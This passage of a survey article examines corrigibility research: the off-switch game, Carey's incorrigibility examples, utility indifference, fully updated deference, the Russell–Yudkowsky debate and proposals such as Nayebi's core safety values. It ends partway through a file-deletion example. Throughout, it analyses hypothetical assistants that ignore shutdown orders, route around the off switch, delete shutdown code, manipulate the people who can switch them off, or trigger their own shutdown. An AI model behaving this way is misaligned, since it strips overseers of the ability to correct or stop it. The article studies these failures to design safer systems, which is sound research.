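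A larger σ² favours deferring, but too much uncertainty makes the assistant less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a version of the game in which the assistant first gets a noisy indication of what a customer wants. It was most useful when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing an action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available. Too little uncertainty is also a problem, because an overconfident assistant is hard to correct.

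The proof also assumes that her decision at the switch is the assistant's only further source of information about U. If the assistant could learn about U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, get that information and then decide for itself. As it learns more, it has less reason to defer, which is harmless only if what it has learned about her preferences is right.

### People who err in one direction

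With the error rate ε, stopping a good action and allowing a bad one are equally likely. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed that restriction, along with the bell curve and the Boltzmann model. They represent a fallible person as someone who maximises her utility with some probability and minimises it the rest of the time. When there are only two options, choosing the wrong one is the same as minimising utility, though Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, later objected to this representation as counterintuitive.

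Five numbers then settle what the assistant should do. They are the probability q that the action is good, the average value e⁺ of a good action and e⁻ of a bad one, and the probabilities r⁺ and r⁻ that she decides correctly in each case. Deferring is worth

$$q\,r^{+}e^{+}+(1-q)(1-r^{-})\,e^{-}$$

The first term covers good actions she allows, and the second covers bad ones she fails to stop. (The theorem as printed has r⁻ in place of 1 − r⁻, but the last line of its proof is correct.) With the numbers above, where acting is worth 2, the result varies from person to person.

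| Person | Good actions allowed | Bad actions stopped | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Misses half the bad ones | 100% | 50% | 4 |
| Stops half the good ones | 50% | 100% | 3 |
| Allows everything | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| Stops everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The fourth row describes users who are tired of constant prompts and approve whatever a coding agent proposes. Their approval no longer gives the assistant any information, so deferring to them is worth exactly as much as acting. Any penalty for asking, however small, then leads the assistant to go ahead without them, even if its model of them is correct.

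Wängberg and colleagues call the game non-cooperative for a related reason. A robot whose only goal is the person's good may still refuse to let her decide if it thinks she is too irrational to know what is good for her.

### Learning while helping

Defenders of this view also argue that an assistant does its job better when it takes into account that it has more to learn. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, led a 2020 paper on this, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, and explained it in a podcast interview, TalkRL's *Rohin Shah* (2022). He contrasted assistance with a system that has two separate modules. The first estimates what the person wants, possibly as a whole probability distribution, and the second acts to maximise expected reward under that estimate. An assistance game combines the two, so a plan can include learning something later.

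Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice but can't reach her while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, ask about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. The two-module system can't form this plan, because the module that acts can't plan around an answer that the other module will get only later. Alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting doesn't solve the problem, because neither module accounts for what the other will do.

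On TalkRL, Shah described two more advantages of the combined assistant. It asks only what it needs to know for actions it is likely to take. A robot designed only to learn θ might ask Alice where she would hide if Martians landed, since her answer would give it some information about her preferences. The combined assistant can also learn from Alice and help her within the same task, such as by fetching the egg beater when it sees her collecting ingredients. A system built on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would watch her bake this cake and help with the next one.

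These benefits and the off-switch result both arise because the assistant values what the person will tell it later. But Shah was describing ideal assistants, and real ones can only approximate them.

*AssistanceZero* provides some evidence from an assistant that people could use. The assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, where more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are possible. In one case it built the walls too high. The player broke one block, and the assistant took this as a correction and removed the other extra blocks. With simulated players, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from about 71% to 80% and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

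*AssistanceZero* contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. That method rewards answers that look good to the rater, which can encourage deception and discourages clarifying questions. An assistant in an assistance game has no incentive to deceive her, because its reward depends on θ and not on her opinion of its work. The experiment shows that the assistant accepts corrections to a wall, but not whether it would accept being stopped, because the Minecraft game has no off switch.

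### Preferences learned from choices

In the original game, the assistant's belief about U is given. Benavoli and colleagues add the learning by recasting the game as a signalling game, in which one player knows something and sends the other a message about it. In their risotto example, the person reports which of two amounts of butter she prefers, for several pairs, and the robot uses her choices to estimate how much she would like any amount. It then compares a new recipe with the best one she knows, and can make the new recipe, stay with the old one, or let her decide. Her choices are noisy throughout, and she finds it hardest to choose between recipes she likes about equally.

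The main conclusions still hold. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot never has a reason to bypass her. If she isn't, it defers only if its uncertainty about her tastes is large enough relative to the noise in her choices. To see how this applies to real learning methods, Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each reporting 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only the single best-fitting estimate of each person's tastes never deferred. Robots using three methods that kept a range of possible tastes did defer, and they made broadly similar decisions even though the methods differed in accuracy.

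The first of these findings was inevitable, because a robot with no doubt has nothing to gain from a fallible person's verdict. But it matters in practice, because a neural network trained to output one score for each option discards the information about uncertainty that deference depends on, however good its scores are. A rough estimate of the uncertainty was enough to restore deference.

Benavoli and colleagues also considered people who can't rank their options. Someone may be unable to tell two recipes apart, or may care about both taste and health without a fixed way to trade one off against the other. In the second case each recipe has several utilities, and the robot can rank one choice above another only when the first *dominates* the second, for example by being at least as good on every utility and better on one. No other choice dominates deferring when the person is rational and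 the robot is uncertain, but some other choice always does when the person is fallible and the robot is certain.

This guarantee is weaker than the original. If deferring is only undominated, acting may be undominated too, and then the theory doesn't determine which the robot should choose. Benavoli and colleagues expect that robots would defer more often in such cases, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one. This is plausible, but they did not prove it.

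### More than one round

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so an assistant that switches off gives up only the action the person has just rejected. Most assistants would also give up the work they could have done afterwards.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the assistant has two possible actions, a and b. Each use of a is worth −1 to the person and each use of b +1, but the assistant doesn't know this. In the first round it proposes a, and she tells it to switch off. It correctly concludes that a is bad for her. In a single-round game it would then switch off, but here 99 rounds remain. If it thinks b is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, staying on to propose b has an expected value of 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, because she can reject b if it is bad. Switching off is worth 0, so the assistant does nothing for the rest of the round but stays on, against her instruction.

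Both the person and the assistant in this example are rational, and the assistant aims only at what is good for her. The problem arises because "switch off" was her only way of rejecting a, so the assistant can't tell whether she meant "not that" or "stop altogether". Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this by letting her reject the proposal but leave the assistant running. A rational person who knows that b is worth having would now say "wait", so if she says "switch off", the assistant can infer that it has nothing better to offer and no reason to stay on.

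*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the two messages more fully. The person communicates both her preferences among actions and whether she wants the machine off. The machine can block or cause its own shutdown, and a well-designed one should do neither against her wishes. One requirement is that her preferences about the task and her preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other.

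The "wait" reply works only if the assistant trusts her to choose the right reply. Suppose it is 95% sure that its help is worth +1 a round rather than −1. She always says "switch off" if its help is bad, and says it by mistake one time in ten if its help is good. After one "switch off", Bayes' rule lowers its confidence from 0.95 to about 0.66. It then expects to gain about 31 from carrying on regardless for 99 rounds and at least 58 from asking again, so it asks again. If asking carries no penalty, it never has a reason to stop, because there is always some chance that all her earlier replies were mistakes. If each question reduces the total by 0.5, as in the file example, it switches off after the fourth time she tells it to.

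Those numbers hold only if each slip is independent of the last. If she misunderstands the plan, she will probably give the same wrong answer every time, and asking again will add little. She is more likely to misunderstand a longer plan, because dozens of steps and branches are harder to judge than a single action. The assistant could propose one small step at a time, but then the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the job.

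Deferring also takes up her attention. The assistant that was 99% sure its action was worth +10 gained only 0.1 by deferring, so a penalty of 0.5 for interrupting her would make it act at once. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any such penalty, an assistant that is certain of her preferences never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. They count this as disabling the off switch. That is fair in the one-round game, because acting without asking leaves her no chance to intervene. But a kitchen robot that rinses a plate without asking may still stop when she tells it to, and few people would want it to ask permission to pick up each mug.

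It may therefore be more useful to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree. In the 100-round example, the assistant disobeys the instruction to switch off, but it pauses and looks for something better instead of carrying out the action she rejected. This "near-corrigible" behaviour could prevent the worst outcomes even though it fails the strict test, and an assistant that asks only when it is unsure would be more pleasant to live with. So far, though, near-corrigibility describes only a few small examples, and it has no agreed definition or proven limit on the harm it allows. It also depends on how much the assistant trusts her veto. In the one-round game, an assistant that puts her error rate above 0.4 takes the action she would have stopped.

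## The view that correction must not depend on inference

People try to shut an assistant down when they think something has gone wrong, and the fault may lie in the assistant's estimates of what they want. An assistant that obeys only because its estimates favour obeying could then disobey when shutdown is needed. Researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, have made this objection for more than a decade. They want shutdown and correction to work even if the assistant has badly misjudged what people want.

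In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raised this view before the off-switch game existed. Their example, which they admit is overly simple, is an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent doesn't know what satisfies people most, so it has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. More evidence about which drug works better wouldn't change the rule that counts a drugged person as satisfied.

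### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates the objection with numerical examples. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for an assistance game. In Carey's games, a person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and gives orders that the assistant may or may not follow. The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 to her, or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. It assumes that she gives the right order at least 99% of the time.

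The assistant does as she says when it has the correct reward function. The risky action has an average value of −24 before she gives an order, so the assistant takes it only if she tells it to.

With probability 0.1, however, the programmers have made a sign error, and the assistant values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. It is still unsure about θ, but it expects to gain either 2 or 54 from the risky action, and both are better than the 1 it expects from the safe action. If she orders the safe action, the assistant treats the order as one of her rare slips and takes the risky action anyway. In the 5% of games where there is a sign error and θ is 1, she loses 50.

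An off switch doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey it. Carey adds a step before the risky outcome where the person can order a shutdown. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty assistant estimates that continuing is worth 2 or 54, so it continues even if she orders it to stop. With a hard override, the assistant shuts down whenever she orders it to, so she can get 0 instead of losing 50. The table shows what she gets if she gives the best orders she can.

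| Assistant's reward function | θ | Probability | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.45 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 0.05 | −50 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | −1.05 | 1.45 |

Carey illustrates the override with a simpler plan, in which the human always orders the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the assistant disobeys. This plan earns 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The human can raise the average to 1.45 by ordering the risky action when she knows it is good.

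The 0.1 and the −50 are invented numbers. If the probability of the sign error is q, the game is worth 1.5 − 25.5q without the override and 1.5 − 0.5q with it. The assistant is therefore worth having without an override if q is below about 6%, but the override adds 25q at any error rate. However, an assistant with an override also obeys mistaken orders, such as those of a toddler in a self-driving car. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that these assistants may disregard orders. That depends on whether the assistant's model of the person is right, which the assistant can't tell from its own calculation.

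One defence is to test the model before relying on it. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed an assistant that follows every order for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the person permanently. In a repeated version of the game, this test would probably detect the sign error, because the faulty model predicts that the person will almost always order the risky action.

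Carey describes an error that the test would miss. Suppose the assistant's model treats two different actions as the same one, and the assistant always performs the worse of the two. During the trial the person keeps choosing the better action, so the assistant's predictions appear perfect. After the trial the assistant performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, it will ignore every later shutdown order.

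### Getting round the button

Carey next gives the assistant a second route to the risky outcome, which bypasses the point where the person can order a shutdown. The faulty assistant takes into account that it would obey such an order and that she might give one by mistake, so it chooses the second route. The override still works, but the person never gets the chance to use it, and the game is again worth −1.05.

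Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page from an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes the same problem in software. Suppose programmers add a shutdown function to an agent that can rewrite its own code, but the rest of the code still searches for ways to make paperclips. If the agent understands what the function does, the search will find that deleting the function leads to more paperclips.

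Designers could try to remove the incentive to avoid the button by rewarding the assistant for shutting down. In Carey's example the reward is 100. The faulty assistant no longer takes the detour, but the correct one now heads for the button too, because its other options are worth at most 2. Both switch themselves off, and the person gets 0.

Soares and colleagues proved that the problem is more general. If the reward for shutdown is too low, an agent will give up something to stop people pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will give up something to make them press it, and might do harm on purpose to provoke them. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) nevertheless proposes agents whose only goal is to be shut down, with barriers that prevent shutdown until the agent has finished its work. Shutdown is easier to define than most goals, and such an agent has less reason to gather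 resources. But the barriers have to hold, because an agent that can get past them early has no reason to do the work.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, proposed a more careful way to reward shutdown, called utility indifference. An agent that shuts down receives the reward it expected from carrying on. In Carey's simple version, the assistant receives 2 − 52θ or 2 + 52θ for shutting down, depending on which reward function it has. The faulty assistant goes to the button and obeys the order if the detour would lower its reward by 0.01. But if the detour would raise its reward by 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it takes the detour, and she loses 50 when θ is 1.

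Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss. Making the two routes exactly equal doesn't solve the problem either, because the assistant then has no preferred action. The person could break the tie, but she would have to do so whenever the assistant's actions affected the chance of shutdown, leaving the assistant little independence.

Soares and colleagues examined a version that adjusts the payment to whatever the agent does first:

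$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\[2pt] U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};\,a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid \text{pressed};\,a]$$

$U_N$ is the agent's normal utility function, $U_S$ is one that rewards shutting down, and $a$ is the agent's first action. Whatever $a$ is, the adjustment $f(a)$ makes the outcomes with and without a button press equally good on average. This agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't sacrifice anything to make a press more or less likely.

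The agent also won't sacrifice anything to keep the button working. If an action makes shutdown go badly, f(a) rises to compensate, so the agent would still take Carey's detour for a gain of 0.01. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that writes software for construction machinery won't accept even a tiny inconvenience to make the machines stop when somebody presses the button.

The agent also plans as though nobody will press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm, even though heads is no more likely than before. In a more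 complicated setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down if they fail.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might solve the coin problem, but they saw no easy fix for the machinery. *Human Control* (2023) describes a later variant, causal indifference, which does give an agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building other agents that ignore shutdown. But the paper found that no algorithm yet gave a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

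### Fully updated deference

An assistant may stop deferring even if nobody has made a programming error. It gains from deferring only while it can learn something from the person's decision, so if it expects to learn nothing more from her, it has no reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, and others at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI then rules out blue paperclips and gives each of the other two possibilities a probability of 0.5.

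Suppose satisfying the right theory completely is worth 1. If the AI picks one of the two remaining theories, it can expect 0.5. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they really want, which might produce a fair amount of the right colour, and suppose the AI values that at 0.6. If these were its only options, it should let them switch it off, as Russell and his colleagues would predict. But the AI can also refuse, find out which colour people like, and then make the right thing, and it chooses this option because it is worth nearly 1.

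This resembles the 100-round game, where the assistant stayed on against instructions to see whether action b was any good. Staying on could help the person in that game because one of the assistant's hypotheses was correct. Here all three theories are wrong, since people don't want a universe full of paperclips or staples, so by asking questions the AI will learn only which wrong theory fits best.

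The AI can also have a reason to avoid shutdown without being certain what people want. Yudkowsky points out that it will stop looking for evidence once the search is no longer worthwhile, even if some doubt remains. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to avoid shutdown before it gets there.

### Is the prior to blame?

In reply to the essay, Stuart Russell argued that the AI could end up certain of something so bad only if its prior ruled out everything better. On this view, the logic of deference is sound, and the fault lies in the prior or in the model of the human that turns behaviour into evidence. If the prior and the model are both right, an assistant that has learned all it can from the person no longer makes the mistakes she would want to correct, so overruling her would be harmless or even good for her.

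This is a fair answer to the paperclip story, but it leaves open how anyone would know that the prior and the human model were right. People want an off switch for when either is wrong, as with the mistaken 0.02 in the file example.

Russell also argued that small errors are tolerable. If the AI maximises a utility function that differs from the true one by 0.1%, so that people get at least 99.9% of what a perfect AI would have given them, they are probably still much better off than they would be on their own. This holds when error is measured by what people lose in the end, but the size of an error in the code is a poor guide to the size of the loss. One wrong sign makes Carey's assistant value a loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

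Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can state a rule that would get an AI close enough to human values. He expects that any rule now available would lead an AI to values so different that maximising them would destroy everything people care about. Neither he nor Russell offered a measurement, and the result probably depends on how hard the assistant optimises and how much it can affect.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much it helps to have an AI learn what people want. Russell compared this to writing an algorithm to find the square root of a trillion-digit number, which is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that it is progress towards an AI so good that nobody would need to stop it, but not towards one that people can stop. He said that if the programmers left out a line of the learning rule, the AI wouldn't let them put it back.

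Russell also argued that an assistant that refuses shutdown in order to keep learning can't be sure people would allow it to stay on. Staying on is itself an action, and it might use scarce resources or block a railway line. The assistant should therefore ask permission unless staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, in which case he saw nothing to worry about. However, the assistant would judge whether staying on is harmless using the same beliefs that may be wrong.

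### Keeping doubt alive

If the trouble comes from a prior that leaves out the truth, including more possibilities can work surprisingly well. Suppose Carey's faulty assistant gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that its plus should be a minus, and the person orders the safe action. She would give that order at most once in 200 times if the plus were right, but almost always if the minus were right and θ were 1. After her order, the assistant values the risky action at about −11 and obeys her. Any initial probability above about half a percent would have been enough to make it obey.

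But the designers had to think of that error first. They would also need a hypothesis covering an assistant that confuses two actions, and one for every other mistake that could matter. Carey argues that an assistant can't do Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values, so its designers will have to use approximations. Those approximations must also be free of serious errors.

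Doubt also gives an assistant no reason to defer to a person, or to let her switch it off, if her order can't help resolve that doubt. For example, unless the assistant knows how careful she is, it can't tell from her choices how much is at stake for her. Another order wouldn't settle this, so the assistant acts on the average of the possibilities instead of waiting.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell's argument works unless an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's argument works instead.

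Carey's conclusion is less sweeping than Yudkowsky's. He wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The assistant should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework. The assistant could then use inference in its ordinary work without its shutdown depending on what it infers.

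### Recent proposals

Both sides have kept to their positions. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that developers shouldn't expect to get an AI's goals exactly right on the first attempt, and that a smart AI would, by default, stop them from changing those goals if it could. On the other side, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game. The robot still aims to satisfy human preferences, so a mistake about them could affect whether it obeys.

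*The Veto Variable* treats agents with well-founded doubt about their goals as the exception. An agent that regards both its goal and its own competence as settled has a reason to weaken human oversight, even if the goal is good. For example, an agent that maximises the total welfare of a large population has a strong reason not to harm that population, but much less reason not to manipulate the few people who can switch it off, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total. How common such settled agents are in practice is disputed.

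Several researchers have tried to make correction independent of what the assistant infers. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that an AI should defer entirely to its operators and have no views of its own about how the world should be. Harms expects any other preferences, even good ones, to become distorted as the AI improves itself. According to the interview, no AI company is working on this approach. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is less drastic. It proposes changing an existing goal so that the agent accepts updates. The agent shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the order, and otherwise pursues its goal. An extension covers any new agents that the agent creates.

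*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the assistant five separate utility functions. In order of priority, they reward waiting for permission, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. For example, if the task is worth between −10 and +10 and has a weight of 1, Nayebi's conditions require a weight above 40 for waiting. Acting without permission then loses more than 80, while the task can make up at most 20.

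In this design, a sign error in the task reward wouldn't make the assistant act without permission, as long as the faulty reward stayed within the same limits. The design would also penalise Carey's detour, because the detour makes the off switch less likely to work. The assistant waits even for people who make mistakes, because its reason for waiting doesn't depend on how good their judgement is.

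The design still has to get the first four utility functions right. If the assistant learns them from data, Nayebi proves a limit on how often it will fail in a single round. The limit grows in proportion to the largest error in the learned utilities, including errors in situations the training data didn't cover. Nayebi regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem. Learning these four functions is a smaller task than learning everything people value, but the situations in which people need an off switch may be rare in the data.

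Nayebi also shows that a corrigible assistant isn't necessarily beneficial. His guarantee that the person doesn't lose on average assumes, among other things, that she will switch the assistant off whenever her information suggests that its action is worse than shutdown. A user who approves every prompt without reading it doesn't meet that condition, and an assistant that always waits for permission will produce many prompts. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses that problem by studying when to use a limited amount of human oversight, again without trying to learn the person's reward function.

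## The view that assistants should infer with models that fail safely

A shutdown override protects people once they notice that something is wrong, but many mistakes are too small or too quick for it to help. An assistant also has to interpret the people it works for during everyday work, when nobody is trying to shut it down. Some researchers would keep inference for this work but choose human models by what the assistant does when they are wrong. They would rather the assistant follow an order it should have questioned than override an order it has misread.

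*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues for this view in detail. Three of its four authors had also worked on the off-switch game, so they were partly revisiting their own result.

### What obedience gives up

In each round of their game, the person orders an action, and the assistant then takes that action or a different one. Each action has a list of features, such as the length and noise of a delivery route, and its reward is the sum of those features weighted by θ. The person knows θ, but the assistant can infer it only from her orders. The rounds are independent, so the assistant gains nothing by experimenting.

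Milli and colleagues measure two things. Obedience is the probability that the assistant's action in round n, written $a_n$, is the one she ordered, $o_n$. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the assistant earns, on average, than it would by doing as she said:

$$\mathcal O_n=P(a_n=o_n)\qquad\qquad \Delta_n=\mathbb E\big[R(a_n)-R(o_n)\big]$$

An assistant that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so any advantage has to come from rounds in which it disobeys.

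Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route or a quiet one. The route a customer prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, and 90% of customers prefer the fast one. With β = 0.5, a customer orders the route she prefers only 62% of the time. If she orders the quiet route, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she prefers it from 0.10 to 0.15, so the robot takes the fast route for every new customer, whatever she orders. It averages a value of 0.90, while a robot that always obeys averages 0.62. Its advantage is 0.28, and its obedience is about 0.60.

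Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible assistant is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational. If she never errs, each order rules out every θ under which another action would have been better. Her latest order is then the best action under every remaining θ, so the assistant follows it because it also has the highest average value across them.

Now suppose she sometimes errs. As orders accumulate, the assistant's estimate of θ approaches the true value, provided its prior didn't rule that value out. It then picks the best action in every round, including the rounds where she orders something worse. A blindly obedient assistant would carry out those worse orders, so it can't be the best assistant.

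In the long run, the best assistant follows a person's orders only when they are right. This helps most when people often make mistakes, although the assistant takes longer to learn from such people because their orders are noisier evidence of what they want.

### The benefit of the doubt

This all assumes that the assistant's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues think it almost certainly won't be, so they also compared how the assistant behaves under different ways of estimating θ, both early on and when its model is wrong.

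The best assistant acts on the mean of θ under its belief, but finding that mean can take a lot of computation in a complex setting. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the person's orders most probable, takes less. It ignores the prior, so when a new customer orders the quiet route, the robot concludes that she prefers quiet routes and takes one. If the 90% figure is right, that will be a mistake 85% of the time, but obeying her may well be the better choice if the designers took the figure from the wrong customers.

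Milli and colleagues prove that an assistant using the maximum-likelihood estimate obeys the first order whenever an assistant using any other estimate would. An assistant that acts on a single estimate of θ can follow an order only if some θ makes that order the best action. If there is such a θ, multiplying it by a large number raises the Boltzmann probability of the order towards 1. The best-fitting θ therefore gives the order a probability above one half, which makes it the likeliest action. In the Boltzmann model the likeliest action is also the most valuable one, so the assistant carries it out. (The designers have to cap the size of θ, because the probability keeps rising and never reaches 1.)

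An assistant that uses the mean of its belief or the single most probable θ has no such guarantee, because a strong enough prior can outweigh the order. The delivery robot was an example of the first case.

The maximum-likelihood estimate also protects against one common modelling error, assuming the wrong β. Only the product of β and θ matters in the Boltzmann formula, so an assistant that assumes double the true β estimates a θ half the size. Halving every value leaves their ranking unchanged, so the assistant acts exactly as it would with the right β. The best assistant lacks this protection, because β determines how far a person's order can move it from its prior.

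Benavoli and colleagues, who studied a different game, seem to have found the opposite, since their robots never deferred if they kept only a single best estimate. In the game that Milli and colleagues study, the person always gives an order, and the assistant fits its estimate to that order. Benavoli's robots had to decide whether to consult the person, and a robot with no doubts has no reason to. An assistant that uses maximum likelihood may therefore be safe with orders it has received and still never ask for one. In the file example, it would treat the drag as proof that the user wants deletion and empty the bin.

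### Missing and extra features

The guarantee covers only orders that some θ can explain. Suppose the delivery robot has ten routes and compares them only by speed. A positive weight on speed makes the fastest route best, and a negative weight makes the slowest best. If a customer orders the fifth-fastest route because it avoids a school, no weight can explain her order, so the robot treats it as a slip, however many times she repeats it.

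Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error. Each simulated person cared about ten features, with randomly drawn weights, and chose among ten actions in every round. Her β was 0.5 (the paper gives 2 because it defines β as the reciprocal). When its model had the right features, the maximum-likelihood assistant did better than a blindly obedient one and approached the largest possible advantage. Its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders.

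Milli and colleagues found that assistants whose models left out features people cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Assistants whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still did better than blindly obedient ones and eventually reached the same maximum as assistants with the correct features. A designer who isn't sure whether people care about something should therefore include it in the model.

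The assistant obeys more when its model has more features because more of the possible orders can then be best under some set of weights. With one feature, at most two of the ten orders can be best, whatever the weight. With nine or more features in random positions, all ten can be, so there is always some set of weights that makes the first order best, and the assistant follows it.

The trial period that Carey criticised uses this pattern to detect missing features. During the trial, which lasted ten orders in the simulations, the assistant fits θ to each order separately and checks whether it would have followed that order based on that fit. An assistant with the right features nearly always would, so frequent failures suggest that features are missing and that the assistant should keep obeying. An assistant with this test did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and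 just as well when none were.

The test works best on crude models. But an assistant that knows nine features out of a hundred can explain any of ten possible orders, so it passes, even though the other ninety-one may matter more to the person. Carey's example of an assistant that confuses two actions passes for a similar reason. Passing shows that the model can account for the person's orders, but it may still be wrong about why she gave them.

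### When nobody is teaching

Designers also have to decide whether an assistant should assume that people are trying to teach it. A literal person acts only to get the task done, while a pedagogic person also acts to inform the assistant. A literal assistant assumes that the person is literal, and a pragmatic assistant, which some papers call a pedagogic robot, assumes that the person is pedagogic.

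*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. The robot sees someone take the pavement. If it started with even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, now gives a probability of 0.67 to the grass being off limits. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, gives it a probability of 1.

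The literal robot has learned less than it could have if the person was teaching, but if she was just walking, the pragmatic robot has become certain on weak evidence, so it has no reason to check.

Milli and Dragan prove that the second mismatch is never the better of the two, whatever the task. Write U for the reward they share, with the kind of person as the first subscript and the kind of assistant as the second. Then

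$$U_{\text{pedagogic, pragmatic}}\ \ge\ U_{\text{pedagogic, literal}}\ \ge\ U_{\text{literal, literal}}\ \ge\ U_{\text{literal, pragmatic}}$$

Each inequality follows from a definition. The first holds because the pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person is defined as someone who does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal person would, so she doesn't have to teach perfectly. The third holds because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal person.

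The ranking of the two mismatches doesn't account for how often each happens. If nearly everyone teaches, a pragmatic assistant can still do better on average.

To see how real people behave, Milli and Dragan used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants. Each participant moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group earned a bonus only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. This second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles.

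A literal and a pragmatic robot then guessed the rules from these recordings. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even when people were teaching, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. Yet its human model came from recent cognitive science, had parameters chosen to match these participants, and predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model did.

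Part of the reason is that people who mean to teach don't always do it. The literal model was the better fit for about 90% of the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways that reduced the literal robot's accuracy less.

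### Better predictions, worse guesses

A more accurate human model does not always improve an assistant's inferences. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted the teachers' moves much better, but it did not improve the pragmatic robot's guesses about the rules.

They show with a small example that better prediction can even make inference worse. To adapt the example to files, suppose a designer has nine recorded cases.

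| What the user did | Wanted archiving | Wanted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the file to a folder | 2 | 0 |
| Dragged it to the bin | 1 | 2 |
| Used a delete command | 0 | 4 |

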